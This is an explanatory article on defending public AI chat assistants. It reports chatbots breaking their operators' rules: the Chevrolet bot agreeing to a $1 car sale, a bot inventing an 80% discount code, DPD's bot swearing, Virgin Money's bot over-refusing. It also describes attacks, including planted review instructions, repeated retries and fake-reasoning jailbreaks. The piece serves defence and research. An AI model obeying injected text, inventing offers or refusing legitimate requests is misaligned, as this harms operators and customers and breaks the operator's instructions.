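# Securing public AI chat assistants against hostile users: design, testing and the evidence on defences

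## What is a public AI chat endpoint, and who attacks it?

A public chat endpoint is a chat window, and the web address behind it, through which anyone can send text to a language model run on an organisation's behalf. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large language models and rent out access to them. An organisation that puts a model on its site is called the operator. It pays for the model's use and writes the model's instructions. Shops use these chat assistants to answer questions about products and deliveries, and some local governments, universities and airports have them too.

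*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) searched a public web archive for traces of 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. It found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, a rise of about two thirds in eight months. These counts are only a rough guide to how common public chatbots are. They are too low in that the search left out large customer-service platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, and too high in that it included chatbots that no longer worked. Of 200 sites that the researchers visited in September 2024, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

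### One message through a shop's assistant

Suppose a customer of an online lamp shop asks in its chat window whether an order has shipped and whether the lamp is safe in a bathroom. The window sends the question to a server in a network request. The customer controls everything up to this point. Even if the window offers only a small text box, anyone can bypass it with a program that sends requests with any contents to the same address for hours.

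The server, run by the operator or a plugin company acting for it, now assembles the text that the model will read. The system prompt goes at the top and contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to discuss only lamps and orders and never promise a discount. In a well-built service, a stranger cannot edit these instructions. The conversation so far comes next, because the server must resend the earlier messages to the model with each new one. The customer wrote half of that history. Some plugins store it in the visitor's browser and accept whatever the browser sends back, which lets a visitor forge the assistant's half too. Kaya and colleagues found this flaw in eight of the 17 plugins.

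Retrieved pages come next. The software searches the shop's site for passages relevant to the question and pastes in the best matches, perhaps including the product page with the lamp's waterproof rating. That page may also carry customer reviews, which strangers can write. Kaya and colleagues sampled 100 e-commerce sites and found that the assistants on 13 of them could recount details from reviews, so text written by reviewers was already reaching the model.

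The model receives all this as one long text, with labels that mark the source of each part. Developers train their models to rank system and operator instructions above user messages, and user messages above retrieved text and tool results. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. A stranger can change the model's input but not the model itself. To answer the question about shipping, the model needs facts that are not in the text, so it produces a tool call, which is a request for the server to run a function, here an order lookup. The server runs it and adds the result to the text. The order number in that request came from the customer's message, so a stranger can influence the tool call as well.

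Finally, the model drafts a reply. A guardrail, often a second model, may screen the draft before the customer's browser displays it. Strangers can't turn the guardrail off, but they can try to steer the model towards a reply that it won't block.

### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train its model not to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, but a customer might still get a verse out of the lamp shop's assistant by asking for a scene in which a character sings in the bath. This breaks a rule set by the developer, not the shop, so the same trick might work on any site that uses the model.

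In a direct prompt injection, a user's message gets the model to break the operator's instructions. For example, a customer persuades the lamp assistant to write a birthday poem. Model developers don't object to birthday poems, but the shop wanted the assistant to stick to lamps. Operators nearly always have such a rule. Kaya and colleagues recovered the system prompts of 219 live chatbots, and 97% contained an instruction to turn away questions outside the bot's scope.

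Indirect prompt injection also breaks the operator's rules, but the instruction is in something the assistant reads, not in what the person chatting types. For example, someone might post a review of a lamp saying that any assistant describing the product should end its answer with the word "marmalade". The next customer who asks about the lamp could then get an answer ending in that word. That customer has done nothing wrong and may not know where the word came from. The review stays on the page, so it can affect later customers too.

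*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on automated attacks, makes a similar distinction. Both kinds of injection use untrusted instructions against the people the model is working for, while a jailbreak targets the refusals the developer trained in. A developer can train a model against jailbreaks for every operator at once, but it can't know that a particular shop caps its discounts at 10%. A model with excellent refusals may therefore still break an operator's own rules, for example by writing the poem.

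### Who attacks, and how hard they try

Many people attack public chat assistants for fun. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed dozens of people who attack language models, a group that, according to NVIDIA, ranged from security professionals to hobbyists and artists. The journal version, *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), reports that they were motivated by curiosity and enjoyment, along with some concern about the technology's harms. Thieves don't volunteer for interviews, so the sample probably makes attackers look more benign than they are. Most curious visitors will probably send only a few messages over a few minutes, but there can be a great many of these visitors. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge to hack an AI assistant in which all 6,000 attempts had failed, and warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still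 succeed.

Other attackers want free use of the model. Good models cost money, and a support bot that will write software can replace a paid subscription at the operator's expense. Some people do this partly as a prank. A developer who connected Chipotle's support bot to a coding tool told Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* that it "started as a joke", although Chipotle had earlier denied that its bot could write code. Others do it for profit. Fortune (2026) reported that Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, put token thieves (people who open accounts at AI firms to steal computing credit) at one in six new customer signups, and some of them resell what they take. Collison was describing AI companies, not shops' chat windows, so the figure is only evidence of demand. A reseller will put in as much work as the resale price justifies,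 which can mean days of programming for one working connection.

Customers after money want a refund they are not owed, a larger discount, or a written promise they can later hold the company to. They may have a real account and a real order, which makes them hard to distinguish from customers with a genuine complaint. Little has been published on how long they persist, so the best guide is the sum at stake. Someone seeking a refund on a $400 lamp has reason to try again the next day with a different story.

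Fraudsters after other people's data have more to gain and can be more patient. They want names, addresses and order histories, so they need an assistant connected to customer records. They can use a program to try many order numbers, or plant instructions in a review and wait for the assistant to read it. Such connections are becoming more common. Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots using tools from the most popular plugin in their study two months after it added them, and 42 of these chatbots had custom tools for jobs such as order tracking.

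People seeking dangerous content can use a shop's assistant to reach the general-purpose model behind it. They want material that the developer trained the model to withhold, and they will reword a request many times or copy a method from elsewhere. If the lamp shop's assistant keeps refusing, they can usually try another shop's instead, so they have little reason to persist unless they have found that the lamp shop has weaker checks than the developer's own service.

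Researchers, paid or amateur, want a failure they can report, and they supply the best figures on how much effort attackers make. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Entrants averaged some 585 attempts each, and the $40,000 prize pool came to about $86 per entrant. A few skilled entrants had an outsized effect on the results.

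That kind of skill is also becoming easier to get. On scenarios from the same contest, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, roughly matched the human attackers when asked for a single attack, and a model they had trained for the task did far better. An outsider would still have to get a commercial model to cooperate. Even so, the time an attacker is willing to spend is becoming a poor guide to the quality of the attack.

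### Why a public endpoint is different from an internal tool

Many companies first try a language model on their own staff, whom they can identify, question and discipline if something goes wrong. A public endpoint takes messages from people nobody has vetted. Often these users have no account to suspend, and those who do may only need a new email address to replace it. Legal deterrence also looks weak, at least for people who only want free answers. One attorney, in Gizmodo, compared this use to taking too many free samples at a Costco cheese display.

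Retrying takes the visitor almost no effort, and it can work because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a message that is refused once may be answered the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, a hundred times. For half of the requests, a grading model rated at least one of the hundred answers a success for the attacker. Current models have much stronger defences than Llama 2, but they commonly choose their words partly at random too.

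Successful attacks also spread. The coding tool built on Chipotle's bot came with a guide to doing the same to other companies, and dozens of people copied the code. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of their 41 test scenarios and across several model families. Even a false story can attract wide attention. In April 2026 Fast Company reported on a claim, viewed 1.6 million times, that a McDonald's assistant would debug software for free. A source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were believed to be fake.

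### Attack success rate

Testers usually measure how often attackers succeed with the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches a defined goal. A scenario is one goal in one setting, such as getting the lamp assistant to reveal another customer's address, and a tester may make many attempts at it. The rate per attempt divides successful attempts by all attempts. The rate per scenario counts a scenario as a success for the attacker if any attempt at it works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name is misleading because published rates generally describe the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that work.

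If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, even though the attack itself does not improve.

In two published tests, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both rates for several models, from a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, using extended reasoning and without an extra layer of detection, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%). The formula would have predicted more than 99% if all the scenarios had been equally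 hard, but 13 resisted all 200 attempts while the attacker succeeded repeatedly in others. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures that show the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with about 38% under the formula. Neither rate can therefore be calculated from the other without knowing how the successes were spread.

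Both sets of figures are for indirect injection against agents, so a shop assistant may do better or worse. Anthropic also points out that its attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, and that real attackers are more likely to be detected if they keep trying.

The rate an operator needs depends on the decision. A shop needs the rate per attempt to estimate how many bad replies its assistant will send next week. When deciding whether the assistant may issue refunds, it needs the rate per scenario, because a persistent user has to succeed only once. It also needs to know how many tries that rate is based on. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with a single response.

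Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a grading model checked whether the reply was useful. Of the 50 replies they reviewed from one of the three models, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

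## What happens when users succeed?

When a user gets past a shop chatbot's rules, the operator usually faces some computing fees, a dispute over a discount or brief bad publicity on social media. Reports of these incidents range from court judgments to screenshots that may be fake, so operators need to check each case before planning around it.

### Unpaid use

Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app and website, is the longest-running example. *Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024), a post for the security firm Lasso, described a July 2024 tweet that showed Rufus answering questions unrelated to shopping. Fast Company later quoted the post in its account of misuse in late 2025 and early 2026, and that account makes the problem look newer than it is.

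By the end of 2025, Reddit users were saying that Rufus ran on Anthropic's model Claude and that they had got round a simple keyword filter to reach it. Amazon confirms that its software sends each question to one of several models, including Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a model built on its product catalogue. The Reddit posts are the only source for the claim about the filter.

Journalists have also tried Rufus themselves, which is better evidence. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports that the magazine reproduced the misuse. The examples then circulating were a short piece of code and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The reporter for Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* had less success than the headline suggests. Rufus compared two families of computer chips on the first attempt, but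 then stopped partway through an answer about the AI bubble, and the reporter's other attempts failed.

A reader pointed out under that article that comparing chips is a fair request to make of a shopping assistant. The recipe is debatable too, since Amazon advertises that Rufus can suggest quick meals and put the ingredients for a pumpkin pie in the basket, and even gives the weather in Rome as a sample question. Code is harder to justify as shopping help, so Rufus probably did give users free help unrelated to shopping at least some of the time, though these reports give no figure for Amazon's loss. In a worse case mentioned by Fast Company, unnamed researchers got Rufus to list places to buy dangerous chemicals after it had refused to help find an item of clothing.

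The evidence for the McDonald's story is much weaker, since the posts all used the same image as proof. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), a post on a security vendor's site, presents the story as fact, even after an update in October 2026. An anonymous source told Fast Company that the screenshots were fake. The source may be wrong, but an operator shouldn't count this as a known incident.

Accounts of Chipotle's bot, Pepper, contradict one another. In March 2026 a LinkedIn post showed Pepper answering a coding question, and CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported that the company had already fixed the problem. In April a Chipotle spokesperson told CIO that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI. The spokesperson did not answer when CIO asked what it did use. But the coding tool that Gizmodo covered in June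 ran on Pepper. Another developer had first worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server, and Chipotle later changed the product to stop this.

Gizmodo's account of what Pepper could do is more likely to be right. It's hard to see how anyone could have built a coding tool on a bot with no generative model, or why Chipotle would have needed to change anything if the bot didn't have one. The original screenshot could still be fake, even if Pepper could write code.

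### What unpaid use costs

Model developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Nik Kale, a member of two industry groups on AI security, told CIO that an ordinary question about an order or opening hours uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for code easily uses more than 2,000. Kale said that freeloaders would "blow a material hole" in the budget if they made up 5% of a chatbot's traffic.

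CIO gives no price per token, so estimating a monthly bill takes some assumptions. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant has 100,000 conversations a month, 5% of them with freeloaders, and the shop pays $10 per million tokens, whether the model reads or writes them. An ordinary conversation takes 250 tokens and a coding one 2,000. These counts seem to leave out the system prompt and retrieved pages, which the model has to read no matter what the visitor asks, so the last column of the table adds 3,000 tokens to every conversation.

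| | Conversations | Monthly cost, short count | Monthly cost with 3,000 extra tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 95,000 | $237.50 | $3,087.50 |
| Freeloaders | 5,000 | $100.00 | $250.00 |
| Freeloaders' share of the bill | | 30% | 7.5% |

The short count is consistent with another estimate in CIO, by the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, that 5 to 8% of traffic could account for at least a quarter of spending. Counting the extra text raises the cost of the freeloaders but lowers their share of spending, because it also raises the cost of ordinary customers. Developers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so the real share would probably lie between the results of the two counts.

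In both versions the shop loses a few hundred dollars at most, which supports the sceptics CIO interviewed. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner doubted that the misuse would "break the bank", because most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech, another research firm, asked why anyone would bother with a shop's bot when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale answered that free accounts soon run into limits, and that many customer service bots have none.

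The bill can be much larger if people connect programs to the bot. A coding tool may call a model hundreds of times in an afternoon and resend long files each time. Suppose 50 people each put 2 million tokens a day through the lamp shop's assistant. Over 30 days that comes to 3 billion tokens, or $30,000 at the same price. Security specialists call it a "denial of wallet" attack when someone runs up such a bill on purpose. An operator with a spending limit would notice long before the end of the month. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that the coding tool had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs, although that is a lawyer's opinion and not a figure from the company's accounts.

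An operator would struggle to get the money back. Lev-Aritz thought that Chipotle might have a claim for breach of its terms of use, but that damages are hard to quantify when a service is open to everyone. Someone who publishes instructions and invites others to join in faces a greater legal risk, because the invitation is evidence of intent.

Some operators may reasonably decide to tolerate casual freeloaders. An opinion column, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), gives the example of a customer who has booked a restaurant table for twelve people, seven of them with dietary restrictions, and asks the restaurant's bot to check every ingredient on the menu. That request could use as many tokens as a freeloader's request for code. A limit on answer length would block both, which would save the restaurant a few cents but might lose it the booking.

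### Promises and discounts

The best-known promise a user has extracted from a chatbot dates from December 2023. Chris Bakke, a former employee of the social network X, told the sales bot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything the customer said, then got it to agree to sell a Tahoe worth about $76,000 for one dollar. Bakke published the exchange as a joke, and according to CX Foundation the dealership did not honour the deal. People still bring up the story three years later.

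dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* describes a February 2026 case that involved a real order. It reports that a small online shop used a chatbot to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., and that it had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour talking to it. The customer got it to demonstrate its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed. The chatbot gave the customer a code for 25% off and later raised the offer to 80%.

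The discount code was made up, and the shop's checkout rejected it. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer placed an order worth about £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the comments. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer threatened to sue. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. If £8,000 was the full price, the discount would have cost the shop about £6,400.

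All of this comes from one anonymous post on a Reddit forum for legal advice. News sites in several countries, including Russia's Championat, picked it up, but they were retelling the same post, so their coverage doesn't make it more reliable. The story is plausible, since Anthropic's staff talked a model into discounts in a similar way when the model ran an office vending machine. It is also believable that the shop avoided the loss, because the chatbot could write something that looked like a discount code but could not create a working one.

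### Embarrassment

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery firm DPD, couldn't get past its chatbot to a human. Beauchamp asked the bot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was, and it did both. The requests took hardly any skill, but the screenshots went viral. The case is well attested because DPD accepted that it had happened. The company blamed a faulty system update and quickly fixed the bot.

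Some of the better-documented embarrassments since then involved no manipulation. In February 2026 Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its "mother". Woolworths said the likely cause was an attempt by its staff to make Olive more personable, and removed that part of the script. In 2025 Virgin Money's chatbot objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin", which is part of the bank's name. This is an example of over-refusal, which means turning away a legitimate request because it resembles abuse. A company that tightens its filters after a case like DPD's can cause this problem.

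CX Foundation called Chipotle's trouble a minor embarrassment and argued that such a lapse becomes serious only when it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Woolworths' assistant, Olive, came close to a serious lapse. The University of Sydney (2026) noted in a commentary that Olive had also made pricing errors when Australia's competition regulator was already taking Woolworths to court over allegedly misleading discounts. Woolworths warns users that Olive may make mistakes, which, according to the commentary, is hard to reconcile with promoting it as a trusted way to shop.

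### When an honest customer relies on a wrong answer

Commentators on chatbots' mistakes most often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

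The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false information through a lack of reasonable care. A claimant has to prove five things:

- The business owed the claimant a duty of care.
- What it told the claimant was untrue or misleading.
- It was negligent in doing so.
- The claimant reasonably relied on the information.
- The claimant lost money as a result.

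Air Canada replied that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page didn't help the airline's case, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's site more than another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

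This decision is narrower than many retellings suggest. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but failed to produce them, so an operator that did produce its terms might do better on that point. The airline also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the bot may not have used a large language model.

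A higher court has since reached a similar result in Germany. The chatbot of Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments, described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists in fields such as plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors but held no such titles. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment. According to the judgment, Aesthetify's website never called the directors specialists, although it had advertised such titles for other doctors at the company. The chatbot may have confused the directors with those doctors.

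In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims. According to HÄRTING, a German law firm, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that Aesthetify would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. That goes further than the Canadian decision, which was based on a lack of care. The German ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

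Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, also tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but it shows how the CMA is likely to use its powers.

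DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) identified no similar US decision as of June 2026. A 2025 California law already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the claimant was partly to blame.

### Does a manipulated promise bind the operator?

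Moffatt asked a sincere question and believed the answer, whereas the British customer spent an hour working towards an 80% discount. No court appears to have ruled on a promise that a customer extracted from a shop's chatbot in this way. The CMA's guidance doesn't mention customers who manipulate an agent either, so the answer has to come from older rules.

A claim like Moffatt's would probably fail for a user who steered a chatbot into an absurd offer. Such a claim requires reasonable reliance, and the tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because a customer would have had no reason to think the chatbot was wrong. A user who did this knows that something is wrong with the offer. The British customer also got the deposit back, so had little loss to claim.

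The customer could instead argue that the chatbot made an offer, which the customer accepted by placing the order. The shop can't safely reply that no human approved the deal. Ohio's version of a widely adopted American statute on electronic transactions, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, lets a person form a contract with an "electronic agent", a program that acts for a business. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations adopted in December 2024 as an optional template for national laws, similarly attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system. A surprising outcome is not enough on its own to change that. But other rules of law determine what follows from the attribution, so a shop could still dispute the contract on other grounds.

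A Chinese court took a very different view in a case reported by Li (2026) in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. A user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university and got the wrong location for its main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, so the chatbot's promise was not an offer from the company. It also gave weight to the company's warnings about inaccurate answers.

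This ruling is the closest to the problem, but it may not help a shop much. The defendant had developed a general-purpose chatbot and was not selling Liang anything at a stated price. A shop puts an assistant on its site partly to help sell its goods, so it is harder for the shop to argue that the assistant's statements about prices have no legal effect. Companies in Canada and Germany have already argued, unsuccessfully, that a chatbot's answers were not their own, though those cases concerned false information, not contracts.

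Hinojosa, writing for a law journal's blog at Syracuse University, argues that shops should be bound by their chat assistants' promises through apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a business must honour a deal that its agent had no permission to make if the business led customers reasonably to believe the agent had permission. A chat window that carries the shop's name and offers official customer service could create that belief. Hinojosa argues that a general disclaimer should not undo this authority, because the customer can't tell which promises are authorised and the business is better placed to prevent the error.

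That is a good argument for protecting ordinary customers, but it applies only if the customer's belief is reasonable. Few people could reasonably believe that a car dealer had authorised its bot to sell a $76,000 car for a dollar. In the British case, the checkout had rejected the code before the customer placed the order, which was a strong hint that the shop had never approved it.

The law on mistake also favours the operator in extreme cases. In common-law countries such as England, a buyer generally can't hold a seller to a price the buyer knows is a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English court refused to enforce an offer of hare skins priced by the pound instead of by the piece, because the buyer must have realised the error. Singapore's courts applied the same principle to a website in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, decided on appeal in 2005. Six buyers had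 ordered more than 1,600 laser printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. The courts found that the buyers knew the price was wrong, and held the contracts void.

A chatbot's invented discount differs somewhat from a typing error, and a court would have to decide whose mistake it was. The shop's best argument is probably that it never meant to offer 80% off and that the customer knew this, which a transcript of an hour-long chat would help to prove.

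The shop may also be able to cancel the contract for misrepresentation if the customer lied to the assistant, for example by claiming that a manager had already approved a discount. A court would first have to accept that someone can mislead a business through its software. Flattery is harder to object to, because customers are free to haggle and the British customer's compliments about the bot's arithmetic were not obviously lies.

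Modest promises are therefore riskier for an operator than ridiculous ones. Suppose the lamp shop caps its discounts at 10%, but its assistant offers 15% to a customer who politely asks for a better price. Shops often give 15% off, so the customer has no reason to suspect a mistake. Even after asking three times, the customer would be in much the same position as Moffatt. The extra discount on a $400 lamp is worth $20, and the shop would be wise to honour it.

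## Why can a user's message override the operator's instructions?

A user's message can override the operator's instructions because a language model processes both as parts of the same text, and only its training makes it likely to give the operator's part more weight. Using ordinary sentences, customers got the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for a dollar and DPD's to write a poem about the company's failings, although neither company wanted this.

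### One sequence of tokens

Before the model reads the assembled text, software converts it into one sequence of tokens. A set of formatting rules called a chat template puts a marker at the start and end of each message, with a role name such as "system", "user" or "tool" just after the opening marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern markers are special tokens that only the template can insert. If a customer types the characters of a marker into the chat window, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens.

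The model's input therefore contains a reliable record of who wrote what. To find the source of a passage, a program only has to go back to the last special token and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a network with just two layers could do this.

But nothing forces a large model to work that way. The role name is one more token, and the model processes it with the same arithmetic as any other. Its influence depends on what the model learned from examples. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes two sources of this learning. Developers deliberately train models to favour higher roles, and ordinary chat records reinforce the habit because the assistant in them almost always follows the system prompt.

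The markers also help only if the surrounding software applies them correctly. Kaya and colleagues found that most of the chatbot plugins they studied did not give text from outside sources a low-ranking role, so the model had no sign that the text deserved less trust.

The learned tendency varies widely between models. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 downloadable models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the same field name, and varied only how each instruction was delivered. When an operator's line came first and conflicted with later lines, OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed it, but every Qwen model tested usually did not. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, all the models followed the operator's text less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message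 labelled as operator policy. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of replies to pairs of conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict. The results show that putting an instruction in the system message doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, but they are little guide to how often a shop's assistant would give way to an attack, because none of the instructions was one.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

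Web developers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose the lamp shop's website looks up a customer's orders by pasting the name the customer types into an SQL command. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps read everyone's orders.

A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the typed text separately to fill the blank. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills the blank, so it can only treat the text as a name to look for.

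David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may "never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Even if developers train a model to prefer some text, or mark some of it as data, the model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

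David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The lamp shop's assistant, for example, might be able to look up any order, while a customer is allowed to see only their own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises operators to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting to eliminate them.

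Special tokens do part of the job of a parameterised query, since a customer can't insert real special tokens into a message. But a database always treats the value in a query's placeholder as data, whereas a model only tends to treat text according to the tokens that mark it.

Strict separation would also be the wrong goal for a chat window. Unlike a name typed into a search box, a customer's message is usually a command that the operator wants the assistant to obey, such as a request to see the brass lamps and to answer in Spanish. The assistant has to distinguish acceptable instructions from unacceptable ones sent by the same person, which a parameterised query does not do.

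### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, proposed a way to train models to do this sorting. It compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is aligned, which the paper defines as fitting the goals and rules above it. It should ignore misaligned instructions, or refuse if it can't sensibly continue while ignoring them. If the system prompt sets up a car sales bot, a request to speak Spanish is aligned. A request to become a gardening helper, or to sell a car for a dollar, is misaligned. So is a question about the equations of fluid flow, which breaks no explicit rule but has nothing to do with selling cars.

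The researchers made training examples in two ways. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels. They then trained the model to answer as it would have if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they had a model write system prompts containing rules, followed by user messages designed to make a model break them. They trained the target model to answer as though it had never seen the offending message, or to refuse where that was impossible. They treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned.

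The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks much better, including kinds it had not been trained on. Merely describing the ranking in a system prompt helped far less. The model also refused some harmless messages that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks would still succeed.

OpenAI has since split the top level in two. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), system messages come from the model's provider and rank above developer messages, which is where an operator's instructions go. User messages and tool results follow. The paper also gives an exact rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting from the top. Then

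*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set contains at least one reply, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

At the lamp shop, the operator's instructions allow only replies about lamps and orders, with discounts of no more than 10%. A customer who asks for Spanish narrows the allowed replies to those in Spanish. A demand for 80% off should have no effect, because no allowed reply offers that discount.

However, the model learns to approximate the rule from examples rather than calculating these sets. Guo and colleagues say this is difficult because conflicts can be subtle, a wrong answer may only mean that the task was too hard, and a model can score well by taking a shortcut such as refusing whenever it sees a password. Their training raised average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests.

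Compliance with the hierarchy also varies widely between models. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer and found compliance rates from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases where it conflicted with a user's message, and followed the user's instructions in 69.6% of cases where they conflicted with a tool result. Each test had only one user message, so a user who kept arguing might override the system prompt more often.

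### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models still fail after this training because they identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, so text that sounds like a trusted role gains that role's authority.

Ye and colleagues tested this with fake reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning has its own role marker, and models are trained to act on its conclusions. The researchers had another model imitate this style in arguments for complying with 313 harmful requests, then put each argument in a user message with the request. Six OpenAI models had complied at most 4% of the time with the plain requests or standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, the average success rate was 60%, and even the GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

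Fake reasoning that made permission depend on something absurd, like the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded about as often as plausible fake reasoning (60% against 63%). But when a model reworded the fake reasoning to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

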